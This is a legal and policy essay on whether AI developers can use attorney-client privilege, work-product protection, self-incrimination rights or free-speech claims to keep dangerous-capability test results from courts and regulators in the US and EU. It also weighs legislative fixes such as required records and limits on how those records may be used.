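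Work-product protection covers material that a party or its lawyer prepares for expected litigation. An opponent can sometimes overcome it by showing that it substantially needs factual material and can't reasonably get it elsewhere. Courts protect a lawyer's thoughts much more strongly. In *Upjohn* the Supreme Court held that a magistrate had made it too easy for the tax authorities to see the lawyers' interview notes.

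Neither protection makes facts secret. The Court said in *Upjohn* that privilege extends "only to communications and not to facts". The biologists could refuse to say what they told the general counsel, but they would have to say what they had seen the model do. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) warns against reading too much into the Court's statement. It describes a former deputy sheriff who relied on it to seek the notes of a lawyer who had investigated her complaint. A litigant can ask a witness for the facts, but can't demand a lawyer's notes merely because they contain facts.

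In practice, a witness may be a poor substitute for a document. Three years after the test, a virologist may remember only that the volunteers did "rather well" with the model's help, while the report would give their scores.

### Documents with two purposes

A safety assessment can help a lawyer advise on the risk of a lawsuit, and it can help engineers decide whether to release a model. Courts have to decide how important the legal purpose must be for the assessment to stay secret. Perkins Coie's *The Purpose, A Purpose?* (2021) ranks the tests they use. The most lenient requires that someone made the communication because of expected litigation. A stricter test requires that legal advice was "a" primary purpose, and the strictest requires that it was "the" primary purpose.

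The D.C. Circuit's *In re Kellogg Brown & Root, Inc.* (2014) is the case that would help the laboratory most. A former employee had accused the company, a defence contractor, of defrauding the government, and he wanted the records of its internal investigation. The trial judge ordered the company to produce them. Hughes Hubbard's *Righting the Ship* explains that the judge considered it a "compliance investigation" required by regulations and company policy, and thought the company would have carried it out whether or not it wanted legal advice. The appeals court reversed him. It held that the privilege applies if legal advice was one of the significant purposes of the investigation, even if a regulation required it. The protection also extends to non-lawyers working on the lawyers' behalf.

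A court might reject the laboratory's argument that its virologists are in the same position as Kellogg's investigators. Kellogg's investigators were looking into whether anyone had broken the rules, which a lawyer needs to know before giving advice. The virologists are measuring what a model can do, and the laboratory needs that measurement even if it never speaks to a lawyer.

Federal courts in California follow the Ninth Circuit's *In re Grand Jury* (2021, amended 2022), under which privilege depends on the primary purpose of a communication. The case concerned tax documents, and the court left open whether "a" primary purpose might sometimes be enough. It also said that the reasoning in *Kellogg* carried less force outside internal investigations. The Supreme Court heard argument in January 2023 but dismissed the case two weeks later without deciding it, so the laboratory's plan might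 work in federal court in Washington but not in San Francisco.

### What happened to data-breach reports

Hacked companies often try something much like the general counsel's plan. They have a law firm commission the technical investigation they need anyway, hoping to keep the report out of court.

Capital One already had a contract with the security company Mandiant when a hacker took data on about 100 million Americans in 2019. The bank's law firm then signed a new agreement for Mandiant to do much the same work and send its report to the lawyers. The bank shared that report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give the report to the customers who were suing, because the bank would have commissioned a similar one even without the threat of a lawsuit.

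Clark Hill, a law firm that suffered a cyberattack, said it had run one investigation for business purposes and another for its lawyers. The judge rejected this account and, according to Morrison Foerster's *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege*, found that the firm had really wanted its investigators' cybersecurity expertise rather than legal advice. Rutter's, a chain of convenience stores, also lost in 2021. Its lawyers had hired investigators to find out whether anyone had stolen card data, and the court reasoned that a company that didn't yet know whether it had a problem was not preparing for a lawsuit about it. The same reasoning would count against the laboratory, because a biology trial before release is also meant to find out whether there is a problem.

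Some companies have succeeded in keeping reports secret. Experian did so with a Mandiant report in 2017, partly because its lawyers had not given the full version to the company's own security team. The precedent is awkward for safety because a company improves its chance of keeping a report privileged by withholding it from the people who could fix the problems it describes.

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examines how this affects the reports, based on interviews with more than sixty people who deal with data breaches, including lawyers, insurers and forensic investigators. A companion paper, *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), draws on 69 expert interviews, data on commercial relationships between the firms involved, and an online workshop held to check the findings.

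The interviewees said lawyers told investigators not to recommend security improvements and restricted which of the client's staff could see the findings. Increasingly, lawyers asked for no final written report. According to The Stack, investigators who did write one were often told to avoid "gratuitous language" about best practice. The FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* quotes the study's finding that, even before any attack, some lawyers explicitly tried to prevent risk assessments that marked glaring weaknesses, for instance with red labels. Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022) reports that lawyers restricted written reports further after a federal court ordered a company to hand one over.

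Interviews can't show how often this happens, or how many later attacks a franker report would have prevented. But the lawyers interviewed had little reason to exaggerate a practice that reflects badly on them. The pressure on AI developers is probably stronger, if anything. The study's participants generally thought that firms gained far more from reducing the risk of an attack than they lost by creating documents that could be used against them, but a hacked company suffers much of the damage itself, unlike a laboratory whose model helps someone attack strangers.

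### What the courts held about Meta's lawyers

A dispute over Meta's research on teenagers shows how courts treat lawyers who try to change safety research. In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court ruled on four documents in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* that contained messages between Meta researchers. The messages were written between November 2022 and July 2023, when Meta already faced a large group of lawsuits over harm to young users. In two of the documents, the researchers relayed lawyers' advice to remove parts of a study that showed Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government enforcers could use those parts. A third described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign mental health research. The fourth concerned legal advice on a presentation to executives about harmful content.

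Williams assumed that the messages were privileged and applied the crime-fraud exception, which removes the privilege when a client uses a lawyer's advice to further a crime or fraud. She found probable cause to believe Meta had sought and followed advice to "obfuscate its potential liability" in the other lawsuits. In her view the exception also covers misconduct "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system", and she did not say which category Meta's conduct fell into. She ordered the company to hand over the four documents. She did not find that Meta had committed a crime or fraud, writing in a footnote that this question was not before her. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

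Two California courts considered the same documents in 2026 and refused to apply the exception. Berman (2026), in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, describes the federal decision. The court agreed that advice to destroy evidence could lose its privilege, but Meta had kept the earlier versions of its research, so nothing was missing. The court let Meta withhold the messages but ordered the company to produce the earlier versions. The plaintiffs could try again if those versions turned out not to exist. The state court in Los Angeles held that advice about the direction of research, or about whether to publish it, stays privileged unless the company destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation.

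Meta also asked the District of Columbia's highest court to overturn Williams's orders. According to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), the court declined in July 2026 only because the record did not "clearly and indisputably" rule out her conclusion, which does not mean the court agreed with her.

Another federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, has since questioned whether such advice is privileged. A former Meta researcher was due to testify that company lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. The Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports her view that a lawyer's comments on ongoing research are business advice, which the privilege does not cover. She said she would still examine each communication separately. In an example she gave, a researcher writes report A, receives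 privileged advice to change it, and publishes a revised version. The researcher can generally testify about what report A contained, though the advice may stay secret.

Even a weak claim of privilege can take up much of an opponent's time. In October 2026 Meta agreed to have an independent official review its privilege claims again, after a judge refused to let the company use an AI tool to recheck 170,000 documents (Atkins (2026), *Meta To Rereview MDL Privilege Claims Under Special Master*).

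### The case for confidential advice

The best argument for privilege is that people who fear exposure won't ask lawyers how to obey the law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supported Meta, quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *Upjohn* that "an uncertain privilege" is little better than none. Williams herself quoted a remark attributed to the lawyer and statesman Elihu Root, that half of a decent lawyer's practice is "telling would-be clients that they are damned fools and should stop". If the chief executive could not speak to her general counsel in confidence, she might cancel the biology trial without learning that doing so was illegal.

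The Chamber, a business lobby, adds that lawyers often make documents more accurate. If a biologist writes that the model "can build a bioweapon" after a few worrying conversations with it, a lawyer may reasonably ask her to say what she tested and saw. But the same lawyer could use that meeting to get rid of an accurate finding.

This argument supports secrecy for advice much better than for test results. Courts protect advice because clients might not otherwise seek it, but a developer with a testing duty has to run the test whether or not the results stay secret. A defender of *Kellogg* could answer that even in a compulsory investigation, staff will speak less frankly if they expect a court to read what they say. That is a fair point about interviews with employees, but it applies less to the scores volunteers get in a trial.

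### Which parts of the file could an opponent obtain?

The table shows how these rules would apply to the laboratory's biology trial in the event of a lawsuit in an American court. It leaves out trade secrets, which a judge can usually protect by limiting who sees a document.

| Material | Could a court order the laboratory to produce it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Report published or filed with a regulator | Yes | The laboratory wrote it for outsiders |
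| Raw test logs and scores | Almost certainly, if they still exist | They record facts, and sending them to a lawyer does not change that |
| Full assessment by the safety team | Probably | Staff need it to decide on the release |
| Full assessment commissioned by a law firm | Uncertain | The answer depends on its purpose and on the court |
| Drafts | Often the text, but not legal advice about it | Changes to research are facts, even when the reason for them is privileged |
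| Lawyers' comments | Not if they give legal advice | Comments on how to run the trial may count as business advice |

A legal duty to test weakens the laboratory's claim to work-product protection for the full assessment. The laboratory would have to show that it prepared the document because it expected litigation, and its opponent would reply that it had to prepare the document anyway. The laboratory may still be able to claim attorney-client privilege, since *Kellogg* allows that privilege to cover investigations that the law requires.

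The laboratory would have a stronger claim to secrecy after an attack. If its lawyers then hired virologists to prepare for the lawsuits, federal procedure would normally let it withhold even the facts those experts learned, unless it called them as witnesses. An opponent could obtain those facts only in exceptional circumstances, perhaps if the laboratory had withdrawn the model and nobody else could test it.

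Drafts are the most promising way to catch a sanitized document. If an early draft says that volunteers completed four of the five stages and the final version mentions only the stage they failed, a reader can see what changed without the lawyers' emails. This works only if the early draft was kept, as Meta's earlier versions were in its document archive. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a developer to keep drafts, and until a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable, a company is mostly free to delete them.

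Privilege can also hide the decision not to test. A lawyer's reminder that the trial is compulsory is probably privileged, so a prosecutor trying to prove wilful blindness may be unable to use it. If a lawyer advised the chief executive to skip a compulsory trial, the crime-fraud exception to privilege might apply. Under Williams's broad version, helping a client evade a testing duty might count as misconduct. A court that limits the exception to crimes and frauds might not apply it to a civil breach of SB 53. Where no law requires the trial, advice against running it looks like ordinary advice on reducing legal risk and would very likely stay secret.

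The exception is hard to apply to legal advice given after the event. In a copyright case about Meta's AI training, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) refused to apply it because the plaintiffs cited no authority for extending it to documents created after the alleged crime was complete. A lawyer's later review of why the laboratory skipped its trial would probably fall outside the exception for the same reason.

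### Why summaries leave more room for secrecy

A developer can't use privilege to withhold something that a statute requires it to hand over, so privilege matters more when the statute requires less disclosure. Once a developer has written a Model Report, including evaluation results, for the EU's AI Office, it can hardly claim that the report is a confidential message to its lawyer. The Office's duty of confidentiality doesn't bind the developer, so a family suing in the United States could ask the court to order the developer to produce its own copy.

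SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act require only summaries, so the laboratory can publish one page on the biology trial. Anyone who wants the other eighty pages must sue or investigate, and then argue about privilege. The 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have made privilege harder to claim, because a compulsory record written so that outsiders can repeat the tests is hard to present as legal advice.

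Publishing the summary probably would not waive the laboratory's privilege over the full report. The District of Columbia argued that Meta had waived privilege when a senior executive denied in an interview that the company commissioned research and then buried it. Williams rejected the argument because the executive had not revealed any specific communication with a lawyer and Meta had not made the statement to gain an advantage in litigation. A summary that quoted the lawyers' report at length would be riskier.

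The general counsel's plan therefore lets the laboratory waive the privilege and publish the report if the trial goes well, or claim the privilege and say as little as the statute allows if it goes badly. Courts limit this by refusing to let a party disclose the helpful part of its privileged material in a lawsuit while withholding the rest on the same subject, but they can do little about a company that discloses nothing.

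A legislature could mostly prevent lawyers from keeping compelled safety assessments secret while leaving legal advice protected. It could require the safety team to record the method and results in its own file, and provide that a lawyer's involvement does not make that file privileged. Schwarcz and colleagues similarly propose separating the technical response to a data breach from lawyers' efforts to keep it confidential.

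### In-house lawyers in Europe

The European Union gives companies less protection, at least in competition cases. In 2003, European Commission officials searched the British offices of Akzo Nobel and its subsidiary Akcros for evidence of anti-competitive practices. They copied emails between a manager and one of Akzo's own lawyers. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Akzo Nobel Chemicals Ltd v Commission* (2010) that privilege does not cover communications with in-house lawyers in competition cases. It reasoned that a lawyer employed by a company is not independent enough of it, even if he belongs to a professional bar.

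It is uncertain whether this rule applies to the AI Act. Mondaq's *ECJ Decides Status of Legal Advice Given by In-House Counsel* interprets the ruling as covering any enforcement by EU institutions. That seems more likely to be right for general-purpose models, because the AI Office is part of the Commission and the court's doubts about employed lawyers are not specific to cartels. But the judgment is about competition law, and a developer could ask the court to limit it to that field.

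National authorities, which supervise most high-risk systems, may follow different rules. WilmerHale's *No legal privilege in EU competition law investigations for in-house lawyers* notes that national competition authorities apply their own countries' privilege rules, some of which protect in-house lawyers' advice. If national authorities do the same under the AI Act, the maker of hiring software could have more protection for its in-house advice than the maker of a frontier model.

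Hiring an outside firm might not help an American laboratory either. Under an earlier judgment, *AM&S v Commission* (1982), the privilege covers only communications that are with independent lawyers entitled to practise in a member state and are connected with the client's right to defend itself. If the Commission applied that rule under the AI Act, it could demand advice from the laboratory's Californian law firm as well as from its general counsel.

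## Can a company or its executives refuse to make or hand over the records?

An American company can't refuse to make or hand over safety records on the ground that they would incriminate it. Its executives can't withhold the company's records either, even if they could send the executives to prison, though executives can usually refuse to answer questions. It is less clear whether the law can make an executive personally write a damaging assessment of her own product. In Europe, companies have a narrow right not to confess, and individuals have a broader right to stay silent.

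The objections here concern the records themselves, not the legal advice that privilege can protect. Suppose the laboratory ran its biology trial, got a bad result and released the model anyway, and someone then used the model in an attack. A federal grand jury, which decides whether to bring criminal charges, orders the laboratory to produce the trial report and calls the chief executive to testify. The only copy of the report is on her work laptop.

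### Records that belong to the company

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from compelling a person to be a witness against himself in a criminal case. In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), the Supreme Court held that corporations do not have this protection. It reasoned that because the state creates corporations, it may demand to see their books.

The chief executive might claim the right for herself, because handing over the file would confirm that the report exists, that she had it and that it is genuine. Randy Braswell made much the same argument to the Supreme Court in *Braswell v. United States* (1988). He ran his business under his own name until 1980, then moved it into a corporation and later set up a second one. The other directors, his wife and mother, had no real authority. When a grand jury demanded the companies' records, he refused.

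The Court held by five votes to four that Braswell could not try to show that producing his companies' records would incriminate him, because a person who holds a company's records acts as its agent. He would have been entitled to try if he had never incorporated.

The majority's one concession was that prosecutors may not tell the jury that Braswell personally delivered the documents. They may still say that his company did, and the jury may infer from his senior position that he knew what the documents contained. This concession would not help the chief executive much, since jurors will readily assume that she had read a report about a release she approved.

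Justice Anthony Kennedy argued in dissent that a person should not lose a constitutional right by taking a job. He would have let the government grant Braswell immunity limited to the act of handing over the papers. The majority replied that, under such immunity, prosecutors who later charged Braswell would have to prove that all their evidence came from independent sources, and might lose evidence they had obtained properly.

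The rule also covers unions and partnerships, including a three-person law firm. A Justice Department brief (2019) quotes a trial court that applied the rule to limited liability companies. The Supreme Court left open whether the rule applies when the custodian is the company's only employee, since a jury would then know who had produced the records, but no frontier developer has only one employee.

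### What an executive can refuse to say

The chief executive can refuse to say when she read the report or what the biologists told her, if the answers might incriminate her. In *Curcio v. United States* (1957), the secretary-treasurer of a union branch told a grand jury that he did not have the union's books and refused to say where they were. A lower court held him in contempt, and the Supreme Court reversed. The Court later explained in *Braswell* that the distinction is between oral testimony and producing records.

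This gives a company that prefers not to know more reason to keep findings out of writing. If the laboratory had passed on its results by phone and kept no minutes, the company would have no document to produce, and anyone who heard the results and reasonably feared prosecution could refuse to testify. Prosecutors could offer immunity to less important witnesses, such as the virologists, but they could not then use a witness's testimony, or evidence it led them to, against that witness. A duty to record the findings removes most of this advantage, because the company must then have a document and no employee can lawfully withhold it.

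### Records the law requires people to keep

The required-records doctrine matters most when the government demands records from an individual rather than a company. It comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Shapiro v. United States* (1948). Shapiro sold fruit and vegetables wholesale during the Second World War, when federal rules limited prices and required traders to keep sales records. Officials ordered him to produce his invoices and ledgers. He complied under protest, and the government prosecuted him for forcing customers to buy one product to get another. The Court upheld his conviction, holding that he had no right to withhold business records that a valid regulation required him to keep.

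Supporters of the price-control bill had told the Senate that the bill needed a record-keeping duty because, without one, a trader who kept no records could break the law with little fear of detection.

The Supreme Court limited the doctrine in January 1968 in *Marchetti v. United States* and *Grosso v. United States*, reversing the convictions of two men who had not complied with federal gambling tax laws. Those laws required gamblers to register and file monthly returns, and the tax authorities passed information on to prosecutors. Because every state except Nevada broadly prohibited gambling, filling in the forms amounted to confessing. *Grosso* lists three conditions behind the doctrine: the government's purpose must be essentially regulatory, the records must be of a kind the person has customarily kept, and they must have "public aspects" comparable to those of public documents.

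The next table applies these conditions to a hypothetical statute that orders the chief executive to write and sign an assessment of how much her company's model could help someone make a biological weapon.

| Condition | Invoices in *Shapiro* | Gambling returns in *Grosso* | The chief executive's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory purpose | Yes, price control | No, the duty fell almost entirely on suspected criminals | Probably, since developing AI is legal |
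| Customarily kept | Yes, ordinary sales records | Doubtful | Doubtful, particularly for a new kind of test |
| Public aspects | Yes, they recorded sales that required a government licence | No | Stronger for a published document than for an internal one |

The doctrine still has force where it applies. In 2011, the Ninth Circuit used it to uphold a contempt order against a client of the Swiss bank UBS who would not hand over foreign bank records. Failing to keep the records was itself a felony, so he could not safely say that he didn't have them. A chief executive with a personal duty to keep test results would face a similar difficulty.

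### Are new safety tests "customarily kept"?

Shapiro's invoices would have existed without the regulation, but an assessment of a new danger might not. In *Marchetti*, the Supreme Court objected that the government had asked for information unrelated to any records the gambler kept, which the Court considered much like demanding oral testimony. The chief executive could raise the same objection to an order to write down whether her model could help kill people.

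The government could describe a new biology test as another record of a familiar kind, since large developers already test their models and record the scores. The Justice Department's *Civil Resource Manual 154* also uses slightly broader wording than *Grosso*, referring to records that contain the type of information the regulated party "would ordinarily keep". The regulation in *Shapiro* went beyond the records traders already kept, since it required them to record how they had worked out their maximum prices. But the officials had asked for ordinary sales records, so the case gives only weak support for compelling an entirely new analysis.

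It is also unclear how much this condition matters by itself. In *Grosso*, the Supreme Court declined to say how important each of the three conditions was, because the regulatory purpose and the public aspects were both missing.

A statute that required the chief executive to keep the volunteers' scores and the virologists' methods would be easier to defend than one that required her to state whether she believed the model was safe to release. The scores and methods would look like other technical files, while her statement would look more like testimony about her state of mind.

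### Duties aimed at suspected criminals

A reporting law is vulnerable to legal challenge if it applies mainly to people who have probably broken the law. Frontier AI developers are a small group, but running an AI company does not make someone a suspect, so a duty to test every frontier model before release should survive a challenge. A law would be more vulnerable if it required only developers whose models had been involved in attacks to report on their own precautions, particularly if the reports went straight to prosecutors.

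Whether an executive can refuse also depends on what the criminal law punishes. In an earlier case about Communist Party members, the Court objected to questions whose answers might admit "a crucial element of a crime". If Congress made it a crime to release a model knowing that it had a dangerous capability, and also ordered the chief executive to sign a statement of what she knew, her answer could supply most of the case against her. Today's reporting laws do not create this conflict, but it would become serious if a legislature combined them with long prison sentences for knowing release.

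The Supreme Court's *California v. Byers* (1971) supports a wide power to demand reports. California charged a driver named Byers with passing another vehicle unsafely and failing to stop after the resulting accident. He argued that stopping to give his name and address would have incriminated him. Four justices thought the risk of incrimination was too small to matter, because the duty to stop applied to all drivers and most accidents involve no crime. They compared this duty with other ordinary duties, such as reporting how a product is made or what a factory discharges into a river.

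Justice John Marshall Harlan cast the fifth vote. Unlike the other four justices in the majority, he thought Byers had a real reason to fear prosecution, but he thought the state's need for the information justified requiring it. He also stressed how little the driver had to reveal. An incident report about an AI-assisted attack would have to reveal far more than a name and address, so *Byers* does not settle whether an individual must write one.

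### Who must write the assessment?

Legislators can avoid most of these difficulties by placing the duty on the company, as SB 53 and the RAISE Act do. The chief executive may be able to refuse to write an assessment that would incriminate her, but the company has no such right and must find someone else to write it. Its safety team is usually better qualified to do so than she is. A law that requires an executive to certify a report personally is more open to challenge.

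Even a successful claim would not let the chief executive ignore the whole form. In *United States v. Sullivan* (1927), the Supreme Court upheld a bootlegger's conviction for filing no tax return, although it said he might have refused particular answers. In *Marchetti*, the Court stressed that its ruling barred only criminal punishment for failing to comply and did not strike down the taxes. If the chief executive refused to answer one question about biology, the state might be unable to prosecute her for refusing, but it could still fine the laboratory for an incomplete file.

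### The European right not to confess

European companies have slightly more protection. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a French chemicals company challenged questions from the European Commission about a suspected plastics cartel. The Court of Justice held that a company must supply facts and existing documents even if they help to prove a violation, but that the Commission may not make it give answers that would amount to admitting the violation.

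A court would probably apply *Orkem* to the AI Act. If it did, the AI Office could ask how many volunteers completed each stage of the work and demand the virologists' report. It could not make the laboratory explain why it had failed to control an unacceptable risk, because any direct answer would concede that it had failed. This protection would help the laboratory little when the scores already show what happened.

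Individuals have a stronger right against self-incrimination than companies do. Ernest Saunders was chief executive of Guinness during its 1986 takeover of another drinks company. British inspectors compelled him to answer their questions, and prosecutors later read his answers to a jury. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996) that this use of his answers made his trial unfair. The court added that the right does not cover material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as blood samples or documents seized under a warrant.

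The biology report fits that exception once somebody has written it. If the law requires the chief executive to write an assessment, that document is harder to classify, since it would not exist without the requirement. A European court might treat it as compelled testimony if prosecutors used it against her. Test logs from the laboratory's computers would be much easier to admit.

*DB v Consob* (2021) extended the right to silence to some administrative cases. Italy's financial regulator fined a man €300,000 for insider dealing and €50,000 for failing to cooperate, after he repeatedly postponed a hearing and then declined to answer questions. The Court of Justice held that EU law allows national authorities not to punish an individual for refusing to give answers that could establish liability for a crime or for an offence with criminal-type penalties. But the right does not excuse delaying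 tactics, nor does it excuse every refusal to attend a hearing.

The AI Act's fines fall on the provider, so an executive would need the right to silence mainly if a national authority were investigating her personally. The Act's *Article 101* shows that a provider can also be an individual, so someone who developed a general-purpose model under his own name might have a right to silence that a large laboratory lacks.

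### What the Commission's rules allow

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the procedure for fining providers of general-purpose models. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The regulation has no rule on self-incrimination or silence, so a developer would have to rely on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and court decisions. By contrast, the preamble to the EU's 2003 regulation on competition cases states the *Orkem* rule expressly.

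The European Commission must give a provider at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings against it. The provider can choose not to respond, but anything it submits must be correct, complete and not misleading. It can see the documents cited in the findings, with confidential parts removed. Its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the whole file. If the Commission imposes a fine, the provider can challenge it in the Court of Justice, but the European Commission's *Article 101* allows the court to increase the fine as well as reduce or cancel it.

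If a company stays silent, the Commission can also test the model itself. Its procedural rules let it demand any access suited to the evaluation, including the model's weights, its source code and the same access as the developer's own staff. It can appoint independent experts and require the developer to switch off any logging that would reveal what they tried. If the laboratory had skipped its biology trial, the Commission could therefore run one. The right against self-incrimination would probably not prevent this, because a model, like a blood sample, exists whether or not the person or company under investigation agrees to speak.

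By testing the model itself, the Commission would learn what the model can do, but not what the chief executive knew when she released it. The Commission can normally fine a provider only within five years of the conduct, but that period restarts each time the Commission takes a step such as requesting documents.

### The free-speech objection

A company can also object that the law forces it to speak. The First Amendment protects companies from compelled speech, although they cannot invoke the right against self-incrimination. American courts generally allow the government to require purely factual and uncontroversial statements about a product on sale, but they are much stricter when a law makes a company express an opinion on a contested subject.

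*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law that required large social media companies to report how they defined and moderated material such as hate speech and disinformation. The federal appeals court for the western states held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies express views on politically controversial matters. California later agreed not to enforce them.

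*NetChoice v. Bonta*, which the same court decided a few weeks earlier, involved a requirement closer to a safety assessment. California had required online businesses to assess the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material and to show the assessment to the attorney general on request. The court kept that requirement on hold because, even though the assessments would be confidential, businesses still had to write down an opinion about harmful speech.

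A developer could cite both decisions to challenge SB 53, arguing that "catastrophic risk" is a matter of opinion. The state would answer that a biology trial measures what a product does, and that the number of volunteers who complete a laboratory task is not a political opinion. That answer seems persuasive for test results, but less so for a developer's statement that the remaining risk is acceptable. A law that made developers assess whether their models spread political misinformation would be easier to challenge.

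The most informative case on AI disclosures may be xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013. The law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of publicly available generative AI to publish a high-level summary of the datasets used to train it. The IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* describes how Elon Musk's company sued to block the law under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, arguing that the summaries would reveal its trade secrets. The Fifth Amendment claim relies on the ban on the government taking private property without compensation, not on the privilege against self-incrimination.

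In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticizing xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. He accepted that xAI had the right to sue but found its property claim too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. A developer challenging a safety report would presumably also need to identify the sentences that reveal a secret.

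Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out that the court did not rule that the law is constitutional. In May, Moreno's *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reported that xAI had appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom". In July, 28 scholars and civil society organisations joined Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) in a brief supporting California. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes another brief, which urged the court to allow more transparency about AI systems. A broad victory for xAI would encourage challenges to SB 53's publication duties, though it would not necessarily affect confidential reports to a regulator.

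### Compelling the record but limiting its use

A legislature can compel a record and then restrict how courts use it. Under California's car accident rules, which the Supreme Court mentions in *Byers*, a driver must file a report after an accident that injures someone, but the statute limits how others may use the report.

Congress adopted a similar compromise for dangerous roads. States had to identify hazardous places to get federal safety money, and they feared that accident victims would use the lists to sue them. Section 409 of Title 23 of the US Code bars victims from obtaining or using such information in a lawsuit for damages over an accident at a listed place.

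The Supreme Court considered this statute in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003). Ignacio Guillen, whose wife had died in a crash at an intersection in Washington State, wanted the county's records of earlier accidents there. The county had sought federal money to improve the intersection. The Court upheld section 409 but interpreted it narrowly. The public works department could withhold accident reports it had collected for the federal programme, but the sheriff could not withhold reports he had collected for police work.

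An equivalent rule for AI might keep the biology assessment out of a damages suit but leave ordinary engineering logs available. It would also reduce the incentive to avoid testing. In the earlier example, the firm lost 50 from a delayed release and legal risk if a test found danger. Suppose the legal risk accounts for 30 of that. Removing it would halve what the firm saves by skipping the test, from 12 to 6. With a 10% chance of detection, the fine would then have to exceed 60 instead of 120 to deter skipping.

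A complete ban on using the assessment would mainly harm the people who need it as evidence. A bereaved family could perhaps hire virologists to repeat the trial and prove that the model was dangerous, but this would not prove that the chief executive had known it. The ban would therefore protect an executive who read a disastrous result and released the model anyway.

Lawyers would also try to put damaging material in the protected file. *Guillen* limits this tactic, because putting a copy in that file does not protect an original kept elsewhere. But a company that created its findings only for the compulsory assessment might have no unprotected original.

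How much the ban would hurt prosecutions depends on whether it also covers evidence that investigators find by following up the assessment. Harlan warned in *Byers* that a ban that broad would make many cases against drivers doubtful, because prosecutors would have to show that they could have identified the driver without his report. Prosecutors of an AI company might have less trouble finding a suspect, since transcripts on an attacker's computer would identify the developer. But they would still have to show that their evidence of what the company's executives knew did not come from the assessment.

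A narrower limit could bar courts from using an assessment against the biologists who wrote it, but allow its use against the company and the executives who approved the release. The biologists could then write more freely, and the chief executive could not make a bad result inadmissible by having them record it. The laboratory would still have a reason to prefer a weak test, so the law would also have to require testing and set a real penalty for violations.

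The legislature would have to write any such limit into the law. In *Marchetti* the government asked the Supreme Court to save the gambling tax by restricting what prosecutors could do with the forms. The Court refused, because it thought Congress should decide whether collecting the tax was worth making gamblers harder to prosecute.

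## Does good documentation protect a developer from liability?

Good documentation can help a developer defend itself, but it rarely stops an injured person from suing and winning. Some legislators have tried to offer developers more protection. California's SB 813 originally would have let a developer defeat most injury claims if a private body had certified its model, but California removed that protection before passing the bill in 2026. Illinois's SB 3444 would have excused developers from paying for some of the worst disasters if they had published a safety protocol and followed it, but the bill stalled in committee.

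A law can reward documentation in four ways, and they are worth very different amounts to a developer.

| Effect | What it does for the developer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfies the regulator | Makes a fine less likely, but doesn't decide a claim for damages | Harmonised standards under the EU AI Act |
| Evidence of care | Gives the jury a reason to think the developer was careful | The general rule in American tort law |
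| Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | Makes the other side produce evidence of carelessness | SB 813 as amended in April 2025 |
| Complete defence | Defeats the claim even if the developer was careless | SB 813 as introduced, and SB 3444 |

### Satisfying the regulator

Article 40 of the EU AI Act requires authorities to presume that a company following a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, once the standard is listed in the EU's Official Journal. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request. An authority that wanted to fine the maker of hiring software would have to show that the product violated the Act despite meeting the standard.

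Article 55(2) offers the same presumption of conformity to providers of models with systemic risk. If a standard covered tests for hacking but not for biology, a provider that followed it would get the presumption only for hacking.

Until a harmonised standard exists for these models, Article 55(2) lets providers use the Code of Practice to show that they comply. CSET expected signatories to have less paperwork and more legal certainty than other providers. But signing the Code brings no presumption of conformity, so the laboratory would still have to persuade the AI Office that it had evaluated biological risk properly. The Office would probably find it awkward to fine a signatory for using a method that the Code plainly accepts.

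SB 53 has a similar provision for incident reports. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict as the state's own. According to the text on AGORA, a developer that chooses the federal rule and follows it counts as complying with the state's. If the developer breaks the federal rule, it also violates SB 53.

These provisions determine what a developer owes the regulator. They don't determine what it owes someone its model has injured.

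### Evidence of care

In American tort law, obeying a safety statute is evidence that a company was careful, but a jury can still find it negligent if a reasonable company would have done more. The American Law Institute's Restatements, summaries of case law that judges often follow, apply this rule to both negligence and defective products. The rule exists because safety statutes usually set minimum standards.

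SB 53 leaves this rule in place. It says its duties are "cumulative" with those under other laws and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". Existing law includes the California Civil Code, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care.

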